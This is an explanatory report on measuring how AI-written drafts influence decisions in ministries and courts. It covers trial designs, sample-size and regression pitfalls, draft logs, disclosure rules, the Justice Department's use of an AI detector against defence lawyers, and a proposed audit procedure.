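Criminal justice offers a possible example. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) studied LLM-written legal memos on whether to prosecute. According to Slaw, they had ChatGPT generate over 140,000 memos, and it systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the prompt favoured the defence. A prosecutor with this bias would face a defence lawyer and a judge who don't share it. But if all three consult the same model, the defence may miss the same weakness in the case as the prosecutor.

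Buying from several companies protects against this only if their models fail on different cases, and a difference in methods doesn't establish that. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that AI agents doing research used diverse methods but reached consistent results. The agents could have agreed because they were right or because they all made the same mistake.

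## How could influence on real decisions be measured inside an institution?

To find out whether AI drafts change its decisions, an institution has to compare decisions made with an AI draft to similar decisions made without one. Detecting AI-written text isn't enough. Suppose a transport ministry awards grants for rural bus services, and approves 60% of applications whose memos a detector flags as AI-written and 50% of the rest. The drafts may have led the ministry to approve more applications, or officials may have used AI mainly for simple applications that would have succeeded anyway. Even a perfect detector couldn't distinguish these explanations, and it would still miss AI advice that officials had put in their own words.

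The ministry can do better than an outsider because it controls who gets the tool and when, and it can keep the drafts.

### Assigning the tool at random

If the ministry gives the tool to a random half of its officials, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so the difference in their approval rates estimates the effect of access. It could also give everyone the tool and randomise the order of the options in the draft, so that some officials see a memo that lists minibuses first and others see the same memo with the subsidy first. This shows the effect of the order alone, and nobody has to work without the tool.

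Such trials need many decisions. To detect a change in the approval rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560 decisions in each group. Detecting a change half as large requires about 6,300 in each group.

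These figures assume that the decisions are independent, but a strict official tends to be strict across cases. If the ministry randomises officials, it has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per official and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same official. With 50 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 5,400 decisions by 108 officials.

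Many institutions are too small to detect modest effects with a randomised trial. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, in which 143 staff did a document comprehension task and a data analysis task. With about 70 people in each group and one score per person, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or larger.

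Randomising by case, so that each official sees a draft for some applications and not for others, avoids much of this cost. But people change as they get used to a tool, and the change can carry over to the cases without drafts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. Suppose these are the ministry's approval rates six months into a trial:

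| Official's experience of the tool | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 50% |
| Has it today for the first time | 52% |
| Has had it for all six months | 57% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 47% |

The immediate effect is 2 percentage points and the habituation effect is another 5, so the total effect of introducing the tool is 7 points. The skilling effect is −3 points, so officials who lose the tool decide differently from those who never had it. If seeing drafts half the time forms the same habits, a trial that randomises by case compares 57% with 47% and overstates the total effect as 10 points.

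Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. Their mathematics covers tools that recommend a single decision and stay the same during the trial, so it applies only loosely to a chatbot that writes memos.

The Dane County trial of risk scores, described earlier, randomised by case. Its researchers found no sign that one decision affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the same trial to argue that the design of an experiment can change how judges respond to a tool.

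### Encouraging people to use it

An institution that has already given everyone a chatbot can't easily take it away from half of them, but it can offer training to a random half. Suppose the training raises use of the tool from 20% to 70% of officials, and approvals rise from 50% to 53%. Only the extra 50% of officials changed their behaviour, so the effect among them is

3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 percentage points

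This calculation requires four assumptions:

- The ministry chose the trainees at random.
- The training affected approvals only by increasing use of the tool.
- It didn't put anyone off using the tool.
- Trained officials didn't influence their untrained colleagues.

The second is the easiest to break. If the course also reminded officials of the grant criteria, and the reminder alone raised approvals by 1 point, only the remaining 2 points come from the tool, and its effect is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 points. The result also applies only to officials who used the tool because of the training. Those who already used it, or who still refuse to, may respond differently.

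The Pakistani trial by Mehmood and colleagues randomized both access to their AI assistant, JudgeGPT, and training. They gave 1,197 judges JudgeGPT and a course on using it, 180 JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 only the general course. Without a course for the control group, the effect of attending one could have looked like an effect of the AI. After 40 weeks, judges trained to use JudgeGPT had logged in nearly 60 times on average, compared with about 20 times for those given access and the general course.

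The control judges could still use other chatbots, and 55% of those who answered a later survey said they frequently used generative AI. JudgeGPT with specific training raised that share by only 13 percentage points. Estimating the effect of frequent AI use from this trial would require dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.13, which would also multiply any error in that difference by almost eight.

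The trial's main result is that courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year in a district where a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training. If those judges were responsible for the whole increase, each resolved about 32% more cases, which seems too large an effect for roughly five prompts a week. A district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered, which wasn't random, so other differences between districts may explain part of the increase.

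Appeals per resolved case did not rise, which is some evidence that judges weren't rushing. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence of quality, but they take years. Neither measure shows whether JudgeGPT changed who won.

### Comparing offices as the tool spreads

Many institutions introduce software one office at a time, so researchers can compare how decisions change in offices that have just received it with how they change in offices still waiting. This controls for lasting differences between offices and for events that affect all of them, provided the offices would otherwise have followed the same trend.

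The usual tool is a two-way fixed effects regression:

approval rate = office effect + year effect + β × (1 if the office has the tool, otherwise 0)

The estimate of β can be badly wrong if the tool's effect grows over time. Suppose office A gets the tool at the start of year 2 and office B at the start of year 3. Without the tool, both would approve 50% of applications every year. The tool raises an office's approval rate by 2 percentage points in the first year of use and by 6 in the second, as officials come to rely on it.

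| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| Office B | 50% | 50% | 52% |

Here the regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, A rises by 2 points while B stays level, which gives +2. Between years 2 and 3, B rises by 2 points while A rises by 4, which gives −2. The estimate is therefore zero, even though the tool raised approvals whenever an office had it. If the second-year effect were 8 points instead of 6, the estimate would be −1.

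It is a mistake to use office A as a control once it has the tool. Newer methods compare each office only with those that don't have the tool yet, so the ministry should leave at least one office without it until the end. The regression can also fail in simpler ways. Decker had to withdraw a result about congressional staff because the comparison didn't remove the general rise in AI use.

### Courts that assign cases at random

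Many courts assign cases to judges by lottery. Over enough cases, a judge who uses AI and a colleague who doesn't should receive the same mix, so the cases can't explain a difference in their rulings. But the difference may not be due to AI either, because judges who adopt it may already have been more lenient.

An institution can compare each judge's decisions with their own earlier ones. If judges who adopt an AI tool go from granting 48% of requests to 54%, while the others go from 52% to 53%, the estimated effect is 6 − 1, or 5 percentage points. This estimate is convincing only if nothing else changed for the adopters at the same time. For example, a new clerk might have introduced the tool and also disagreed with the previous clerk about the law.

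Random assignment can also help researchers study when judges reject a tool's advice. *Man and Machine* describes a study that combined random assignment with models trained to predict the judges' own decisions. The researchers used these models to estimate what a judge would normally do, then compared that estimate with what the judge did after seeing the advice.

### Drafts and logs

An institution can use its logs to trace what happened to each draft. The simplest measure is how much of the draft's text remains in the final document. If a chatbot writes 600 words and 420 of them appear in a final memo of 500 words, 70% of the draft was kept and 84% of the memo came from it. Reporting both percentages is useful because an official can keep the entire draft as a small part of a much longer document.

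Word counts miss the changes that matter most for a decision, so a researcher should also record which options the official deleted or added, and whether the recommendation changed. Here are three possible memos about the bus grant:

| Memo | Words that survive | Options that survive | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official adds "not" before "recommend" | 99% | 3 of 3 | Reversed |
| Official rewrites every sentence | 10% | 3 of 3 | Same |
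| Official deletes two options | 65% | 1 of 3 | Same |

A surviving recommendation isn't necessarily evidence of influence, since the official might have recommended the same thing without help.

Hiding some drafts lets the ministry distinguish their influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway. The LLM writes a draft for every application, but the ministry shows the drafts to only a random half of its officials. Wang and Baiocchi call the hidden drafts "silently deployed". If decisions match the draft's recommendation in 75% of cases where officials saw it and 63% where they didn't, seeing the drafts raised agreement by 12 percentage points. Counting only how often decisions match the drafts officials saw would overstate that effect as 75 points.

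Prompts are a rougher guide to where influence is possible. Mehmood and colleagues classified what the Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT to do. In nearly 60% of prompts, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked for something closer to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input. An institution that could check only some of its logs should start with prompts of this last kind.

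### Deciding first

An official can also record a provisional decision, read the AI draft and then make a final decision. Suppose officials do this for 1,000 applications, the draft disagrees with them in 300, and they switch to its recommendation in 60. The drafts appear to have changed 6% of decisions. Some officials would change their minds on a second look anyway, so a second group should reconsider without a draft. If 1% of that group's decisions change in the same direction, the estimate falls to 5%. As in the earlier experiment with faces, this method may understate the influence of a draft that officials read before deciding.

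*Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes a related comparison that Judge Xavier Rodriguez made after a trial over a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. After publishing his ruling, he asked an AI platform that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write findings on one of the claims, without giving it the ruling. The AI draft can't have influenced the ruling because it was written afterward, so the comparison measures how far the two agree.

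The first draft was 12 pages long, with only two or three of them relevant. It applied the same legal test as Rodriguez, but he suspected this was because the plaintiffs, who favoured that test, had filed more briefs. He wrote much more detailed instructions for a second attempt and found the results impressive. But those instructions asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, so the tool was very unlikely to produce a draft saying it hadn't. A fair test of agreement needs a prompt that doesn't contain the answer, preferably one written before anybody knows the ruling.

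In *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, Rodriguez also told Bloomberg Government that the ruling could have taken two months with AI instead of ten. That is his projection, since he never decided the case with the tool. The order of events later mattered for his reputation, when the Fifth Circuit remarked on his use of AI. Zeller replied in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the newspaper article the court cited had described the AI draft as coming after the ruling. A dated record of the first decision would protect other judges who try this.

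### Trials that measured more than time

Most government trials have tested whether AI saves time. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* covers over 20,000 civil servants who used generative AI for three months, and gives the result in working time. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* lists productivity, efficiency, process improvements and outcomes for employees among its aims, but not the content of advice.

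*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers policy questions from over 4,000 World Bank reports. The study used five months of logs, surveys and 20 interviews, which is unusually rich data for a tool in everyday use, and associated sustained use with 2.4–3.9 hours saved a week. The 2,259 people who registered made only 3,797 queries, so many must have used it very little. The study didn't track whether the answers influenced policy decisions.

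Quality is harder to measure, but some trials have done it. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some law students GPT-4 and graded everyone's work without knowing who had used it. The tool made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In a 2024 trial registered as *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, each participant was given four fictional public service tasks, two of them with AI, and outside public servants graded the answers. Comparing each person's work with and without AI controls for differences in ability, though habits can carry over from one task to the next.

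Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) scored court decisions directly in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. They built an assistant for debt cases in which the defendant never responds. Court staff in California have a few minutes to check about a dozen legal requirements in each case. The researchers audited 100 judgments that one court had granted and found four with major defects that should have prevented any judgment.

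They then had 66 law students review such cases, some with the assistant and some without. The assistant recommended a finding on whether each requirement was satisfied and linked to the evidence. Three research assistants had already labelled every case independently, and their majority view was used as the correct answer. Students with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster. A July 2026 version of the study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reports a 6.0% gain in accuracy.

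This is good evidence that an AI tool can change and improve a routine legal decision. But part of the gain may come from speed, because the software marked any requirement that a student hadn't checked within ten minutes as satisfied, so slower reviewers let defects through by default. A court would also want to know how often reviewers followed the assistant when it was wrong, since a higher average can hide new errors.

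### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies have data on far more drafting than any single trial. Anthropic's June *Economic Index* (2026) reports that 20% of work conversations in its chat and Cowork products mainly produced a document or report, and another 7% an email draft. An earlier edition found that Washington, DC, had the highest use of Claude per person in the United States, at 3.8 times what its population would predict, with an unusual amount of document editing. Officials may account for this pattern, but so may the city's many lobbyists, lawyers and students.

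In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) classified over 800,000 work messages from OpenAI's data on American ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups, including law but not government. They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic, a category that includes writing and summarising, so much of what lawyers draft with ChatGPT may be hidden in the same category as scheduling a meeting. The data do suggest that AI affects what governments receive, because communicating with government agencies was among the three most common legal tasks in all seven of the other groups. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that people are more than twice as likely to ask for an output, such as an edited text, when they are at work as when they are not.

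AI companies' usage data doesn't measure influence on decisions, because the company sees the request and the reply but usually not the memo the official sends or what the minister does with it. Document counts are also a poor measure because people work with models in such different ways. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming tool, took a single human prompt. An institution can learn more by linking its own logs to a few hundred final memos than from millions of conversations without the resulting documents.

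### Obstacles

Institutions have good reasons not to give researchers their drafts, which may contain cabinet advice, medical records or sealed evidence. Instead, a program on the institution's own network can compare drafts with final documents and release only summary figures, such as the share of recommendations kept in the final version. Outsiders then have to trust the program, but an independent auditor could check it on a sample of documents.

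Randomising in court raises a more serious objection. If a tool affects rulings, two people with the same case may get different results by chance, and neither agreed to take part. The Pakistani judges gave informed consent and two ethics boards approved the trial, but the judges couldn't consent on behalf of the litigants. The objection is weaker when a court has already decided to introduce the tool and can't train everyone at once, since somebody has to wait and a lottery is a fair way to choose. Where even that is unacceptable, researchers can use closed cases, or drafts that no judge sees until after ruling, though these designs measure less. Introducing a tool everywhere without a comparison also exposes litigants to its effects, without showing what those effects are.

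Officials in the control group may use the tool indirectly, for example by copying a memo from a colleague who has it. If a fifth of them do, a true effect of 5 points will be measured as 4. Mehmood and colleagues gave each judge a separate password and threatened to disqualify anyone who shared it. They also checked whether control judges' survey answers changed more in districts where colleagues used JudgeGPT heavily, and found almost no difference. Randomising whole offices prevents most of this indirect use, but the study then needs more decisions because people in the same office tend to make similar ones.

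Finally, many decisions have no correct answer. Nobody can look up whether a village should have minibuses the way they can check whether a debt claim is within the time limit. A ministry can't measure the accuracy of such decisions, but it can still measure the draft's influence on them. If a random change in the draft moves approvals from 50% to 55%, the draft influenced decisions, regardless of which rate is better.

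Judging whether the change was an improvement requires reviewers who don't know which decisions involved AI, and they will often disagree. Mehmood and colleagues had an LLM compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began, then asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to judge a sample of the pairs. The lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, and their combined view matched the LLM's output 70.6% of the time.

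## How should overseers use these measurements?

Audit offices, parliamentary committees and court administrators need different measurements for different decisions. Estimates for a whole collection of documents can show whether AI text is becoming more common. Logs and saved drafts suit audits, because they record what officials asked the tool for and what they kept of its text. Randomised trials can help an institution decide whether to adopt a tool. A detector's score for a single document is at most a reason to ask its author about it, because when AI text is rare, many of the flagged documents can be ones that people wrote themselves.

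A court administrator can plan next year's budget without knowing which complaints AI wrote. KQED puts the share of complaints with signs of AI at over a third in two California counties. If that share and the number of lawsuits both keep rising, the court should probably plan for more work. The monthly scans of government documents that Atkinson and O'Bryan propose would serve a similar purpose.

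A British police officer asked Copilot for a victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. A detector might have flagged the statement, but a score would have been little help because only the prompt showed what the officer wanted. The officer has since lost their frontline role, according to Bot Mutiny. Without logs, overseers learn mainly about failures like this one, because most use of AI in courts attracts no such attention. Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen reviewed AI use in courts and found it in both administrative and judicial tasks, mostly "under the radar", in the words of a summary of The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026).

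Trials are most useful before an institution gives a tool to everyone, while it can still compare people who have the tool with people who don't. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Olivia Martin (2026) proposes a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the newest models. A trial there could use closed cases, as long as some judges decided them without AI for comparison.

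### Rules in force and proposed

Most existing rules call for checking or disclosing AI text, but few would produce the records an overseer needs to measure its influence on decisions.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What an overseer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-Parliamentary Union guidelines | Voluntary, published in December 2024 | Tools that a parliament has approved, if it keeps a list |
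| UK government guidance and transparency records | In force; records compulsory for some tools | Tools that departments use, but not documents |
| EU AI Act, labels on public-interest text | Start date of 2 August 2026 | Published texts that nobody reviewed |
| US federal judiciary's interim guidance | In use since July 2025 | Nothing nationally |
| US federal rulemaking on AI | Stalled | Nothing yet |
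| Northern District of Texas, disclosure rule | In force | Share of filings that declare AI use |
| Eastern District of Texas, certificate | Court order | Which tools filers use, and for what |
| Florida, certified citations | Adopted in 2026 | False citations, whoever wrote them |
| New York bill S.10741 | Introduced, not passed | Fabricated authorities in judges' writing |

Parliaments have paid more attention to other people's use of AI than to their own. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) tracks activity in 68 countries. Much of it concerns deepfakes and the regulation of companies, though some covers government decisions. In February 2025 Australia's public accounts committee found too little transparency in decisions that involved algorithms and generative AI, and recommended a parliamentary committee to oversee AI. Five months later Deloitte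 delivered its error-filled welfare review to the Australian government. One of three AI bills before Costa Rica's legislature would require an assessment before public bodies use AI in high-risk areas, which could be an opportunity to try out these measurements.

The UK government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells officials to keep meaningful human control over AI. Central departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public. A department could reasonably conclude that a general writing assistant doesn't meet that test, even if officials use it for half of their memos. Counting the records would miss much of the drafting done with AI.

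The EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The bus memo would need no label because the ministry doesn't publish it. A published bus policy wouldn't need one either if a person had reviewed the text and somebody held editorial responsibility for it. Nearly every government document meets those conditions, at least formally, so overseers can learn almost nothing about who drafted a document from the lack of a label. The Act also requires AI providers to add machine-readable marks to generated text. Those marks could be more informative than the labels if they survive copying and editing.

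American federal judges have interim guidance on AI but no national rule. The guidance urges caution about delegating decisions to AI, tells users to verify its output, suggests that they consider disclosing its use, and leaves detailed policies to individual courts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving a prominent effort to write binding rules. The obstacles include the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI. The draft rule the judiciary published for comment in 2025 concerned machine-generated evidence, so it would produce little information about drafting even if it passed.

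Individual courts have gone further with lawyers and litigants. An order from the Eastern District of Texas, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a certificate with any filing prepared with the help of AI. The filer must name each tool, explain how they used it and confirm that every part involving AI is accurate. A researcher could use such certificates to distinguish the use of AI for legal research from its use for drafting, and to count how many filers depend on the same company, but would miss anyone who doesn't comply.

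Lawyers and people who represent themselves in Florida courts will have to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). This rule can't measure how common AI use is, but a court can enforce it without an AI detector or a definition of AI.

New York's bill, proposed by state senator Michelle Hinchey, takes a similar approach to judges. A judge would commit misconduct by knowingly or recklessly relying on fabricated legal authority. Using AI would not in itself be misconduct, although the headline of Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) suggests a ban. The bill also makes exceptions for good-faith interpretation and minor errors. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider how many fabricated authorities there were, whether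 they affected the outcome, what checks and training the judge had, and whether the judge corrected the error promptly. Its findings would be some of the few official records of whether AI errors changed rulings, but they would cover only the cases that somebody noticed. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, so Hinchey will probably have to introduce the bill again.

### The Justice Department and Pangram

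A recent criminal case shows what can go wrong when lawyers use a detector score as an accusation. In October 2026 a federal jury in Texas convicted Khalwinder Bhengura, an Indian immigrant, on two of three charges related to illegal voting. His lawyers had disclosed in some filings that they used a generative AI tool to help prepare them, as the district had recently begun to require. Koebler (2026) reports in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* that Justice Department lawyers ran several of the filings through Pangram, submitted the results as exhibits, and called the case "defense by ChatGPT".

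The results were mixed and didn't show that AI had written the filings in full. The government's lawyers argued that most of the unflagged text was quoted from evidence and case law, so "virtually nothing of substance" seemed to come from a human on the defence team. They also told the court they had been trying to limit the effort they put into their replies.

Quotations can lower the share of a brief that a detector flags. Suppose a 4,000-word brief contains 1,500 words of quotations, and a detector flags 2,000 of the remaining 2,500 words. The flagged share is 50% of the brief but 80% of the lawyers' own text. Even the higher figure doesn't show that AI supplied the substance, because the score would be the same if a lawyer chose the argument and the quotations, then asked a chatbot to write the paragraphs between them. The Stanford study of state courts also found that the detector Pangram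 needed extensive tuning before it worked on legal filings, so a mixed result is hard to interpret.

The defence lawyers gave their side to Koebler's outlet, 404 Media. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), Mario Herrera said he had prepared for the trial in four days while the lead attorney, Nicole Knox, was in hospital. He said he had reviewed and edited the AI-assisted passages, that the government had identified no false citations, and that Pangram couldn't determine whether the law in a document was correct. Knox said that "AI could have never come up with our argument". Overseers could test these statements much better with the lawyers' drafts and prompts than with a detector, though lawyers have good reasons not to show such material to the prosecution.

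Judge Mark Pittman agreed with the government about the quality of the filings, criticising "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments" that he thought AI had clearly generated. But a judge can reject a meritless argument without knowing who wrote it, and a sound argument still needs an answer if a chatbot wrote it. The lawyers had also already said they used AI, so the scores added little information on that question.

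The government's complaint about its workload is more reasonable, because AI lets one side produce motions faster than the other can check them. A court could limit the number or length of motions without using a detector. Such limits would also apply to government lawyers, who have had trouble with AI themselves. On the day Koebler's article appeared, the Justice Department's ethics office revealed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

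An overseer who acts on a score should state the detector's version, its threshold and its error rates on similar documents. The overseer should also show the author the result and give them a chance to respond before sharing it with anyone else.

### Disclosure and its critics

Accountability is the most practical reason for disclosure. A minister who knows that an LLM proposed all three options for the bus route can ask an official who knows the area for a fourth. A litigant who knows that a judge used an AI summary can ask whether it left out important evidence. A general notice that AI "may have assisted" would help neither of them because it lacks this detail.

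Public trust is a more complicated reason. The Fifth Circuit wrote, in the footnote that alluded to Judge Rodriguez's use of AI, that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools", as quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. If perception is what matters, saying nothing might protect a court best, but only until an invented citation exposes its use of AI and gives the public reason to wonder about every other ruling. Re expects that judges will use AI to make their opinions more persuasive and that the public will become more cynical to avoid being fooled. A credible account of how a court uses AI might limit that cynicism, but nobody seems to have tested this on actual rulings.

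Disclosure could also reveal when many institutions depend on one provider. Westlaw's AI research feature was the most popular tool in the Northwestern survey of federal judges. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* reports that Westlaw has built AI features on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 models and sells a "Judicial Analysis" tool, apparently meant for judges examining the briefs in their cases. If an update made the underlying model slightly more favourable to employers, summaries in many courtrooms could start to favour them in the same week without anyone intending it, and each judge would see only a plausible summary. If courts recorded the model and its version, researchers could check whether rulings changed after an update in the courts that used it but not in the others.

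Critics of disclosure worry about stigma. The Texas lawyers disclosed their AI use and were still ridiculed for it, and other lawyers may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. A ban on AI in chambers can also lead clerks to keep quiet about using it. In *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, an account on a legal software company's website of a panel discussion among three judges, Pemberton (2026) favours practical guardrails in chambers over blanket bans.

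Labels also become less informative as AI use spreads. If 95 memos in 100 carry the same notice, readers will stop looking at it. This may already have happened at the computer science conference where 95 submissions contained the same disclosure statement. Fourie and colleagues propose labels that distinguish between kinds of use, which should stay informative for longer.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig objects to shaming people for using AI. *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he observes that important people have always had others write for them, and that everyone accepts this. He asks why ordinary people shouldn't have the same privilege. If society shames them for using AI, he argues, it should also "shame the relatively powerful for using staff". His follow-up Substack post of 4 December 2026, *Against AI-Shaming v2*, subtitled "Welcome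 Judges!", discusses AI-written judicial opinions.

Judges are an awkward case for this argument because they are among the powerful people who already have staff. Nobody expects an opinion to name the clerk who drafted it, so it seems inconsistent to condemn a judge merely for getting the draft from an LLM. But a clerk who has read the file can tell the judge why a precedent is missing, and no clerk drafts for hundreds of judges. These differences justify keeping records of AI drafts, but not treating a judge's use of AI as an embarrassment. An auditor can examine the records without making every use public.

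### Writing for the detector

People change how they write when they know someone is checking. Scientists seem to have cut back on the best-known AI words after researchers published lists of them, and an official can do the same with a memo. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that most of the law firms he has seen using its AI detector use it internally, to check whether junior lawyers and paralegals are drafting briefs with AI. Junior lawyers at these firms have a reason to rephrase the AI's sentences, and may spend time on this that would be better spent checking its citations.

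Officials who know that managers will see detector scores may disguise their AI use, which can make measured use fall while actual use rises. Suppose a ministry writes 10,000 memos a year, 3,000 of them AI-assisted, and a detector catches 90% of those. Ignoring false positives, it flags 2,700. The ministry then announces that managers will see the scores. A year later, 4,000 memos are AI-assisted, but officials have disguised half of them well enough that the detector catches only 20% of that half. It now flags 1,800 + 400, or 2,200 memos. The flagged share has fallen from 27% to 22%, while the true share has risen from 30% to 40%.

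People who write without AI may also adapt. An official who fears being falsely accused of using it might avoid the word "crucial" or keep screen recordings as proof, and neither improves the advice. Overseers can reduce this risk by keeping scores from managers and attaching no consequences to them for individuals. They can also measure things that people can improve only by doing better work. For example, if auditors check whether memos contain a serious alternative to the AI's first option, the easiest way for officials to pass is to think of one.

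### A workable audit

An institution can combine these measurements in a modest annual audit. It first needs an approved AI tool that automatically saves the prompt, the model's version and the draft, and links them to the final document. This should not depend on officials filling in a form, because busy people will skip it. The tool also needs to be good enough that officials don't prefer the chatbot on their phones.

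Auditors then read a random sample. Suppose the ministry writes 10,000 memos a year with the tool, of which 500 concern high-stakes matters such as safety rules and 9,500 are routine. The auditors draw 200 from each group. They find facts that nobody checked in 10% of the high-stakes memos and 30% of the routine ones. The plain average of 20% would be misleading, because the sample contains far too many high-stakes memos. Weighting each group by its real size gives

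(500 × 10% + 9,500 × 30%) ÷ 10,000 = 29%

with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

For each memo, the auditors should compare the draft with the final version and record errors separately from their effects. Bot Mutiny reports that in one English case, a prosecutor relied on a nonexistent court decision when deciding to continue prosecuting a child, but the High Court found that this had not changed the outcome. If the same model is still available, the auditors can also run an official's prompt ten more times. If minibuses come first in nine of the ten drafts, the tool probably has a consistent bias toward them that other offices should know about. If the order varies, chance partly determined which option the minister saw first.

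A detector is useful for checking whether the logs are complete. Suppose 2,000 further memos have no record of AI use, and the detector flags 60 of them. If its false positive rate on the ministry's own memos from before 2022 was 0.5%, about 10 flags are probably wrong, so roughly 50 memos contain AI text that the logs missed. The ministry finds this gap without accusing anyone, and can ask its offices why people are avoiding the approved tool.

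The audit report should include the error rates of both the detector and the auditors. Two auditors could read the same 50 memos separately and publish how often they agreed. Even the experienced lawyers in the Pakistani court trial often disagreed, so overseers should use some caution when relying on a single reader's verdict on whether a draft improved a decision.

Officials are more likely to keep honest records if those records are confidential. The auditors should publish only totals, combining small offices so that nobody can identify an individual official. Managers shouldn't receive names unless there is evidence of deliberate deception. In courts, the auditors should belong to the judiciary and look only at closed cases, so that they can't pressure a judge who is still deciding. Legislators' offices would need a similar arrangement, since a government auditor shouldn't read the opposition's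 prompts.

Higher stakes call for larger samples. At the Home Office's checking rate of 0.3%, experts would read only 30 AI summaries of asylum cases out of 10,000. If 1% of the summaries contained a serious error, the chance of finding none would be

0.99³⁰ = 74%

Reading 300 would reduce that chance to 5%. For decisions as serious as asylum, officials should also record a provisional view before they open the AI's text. The ministry should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the tool, such as serious errors in more than 1% of summaries, because it will be tempted to excuse a bad result once thousands of officials depend on the tool.
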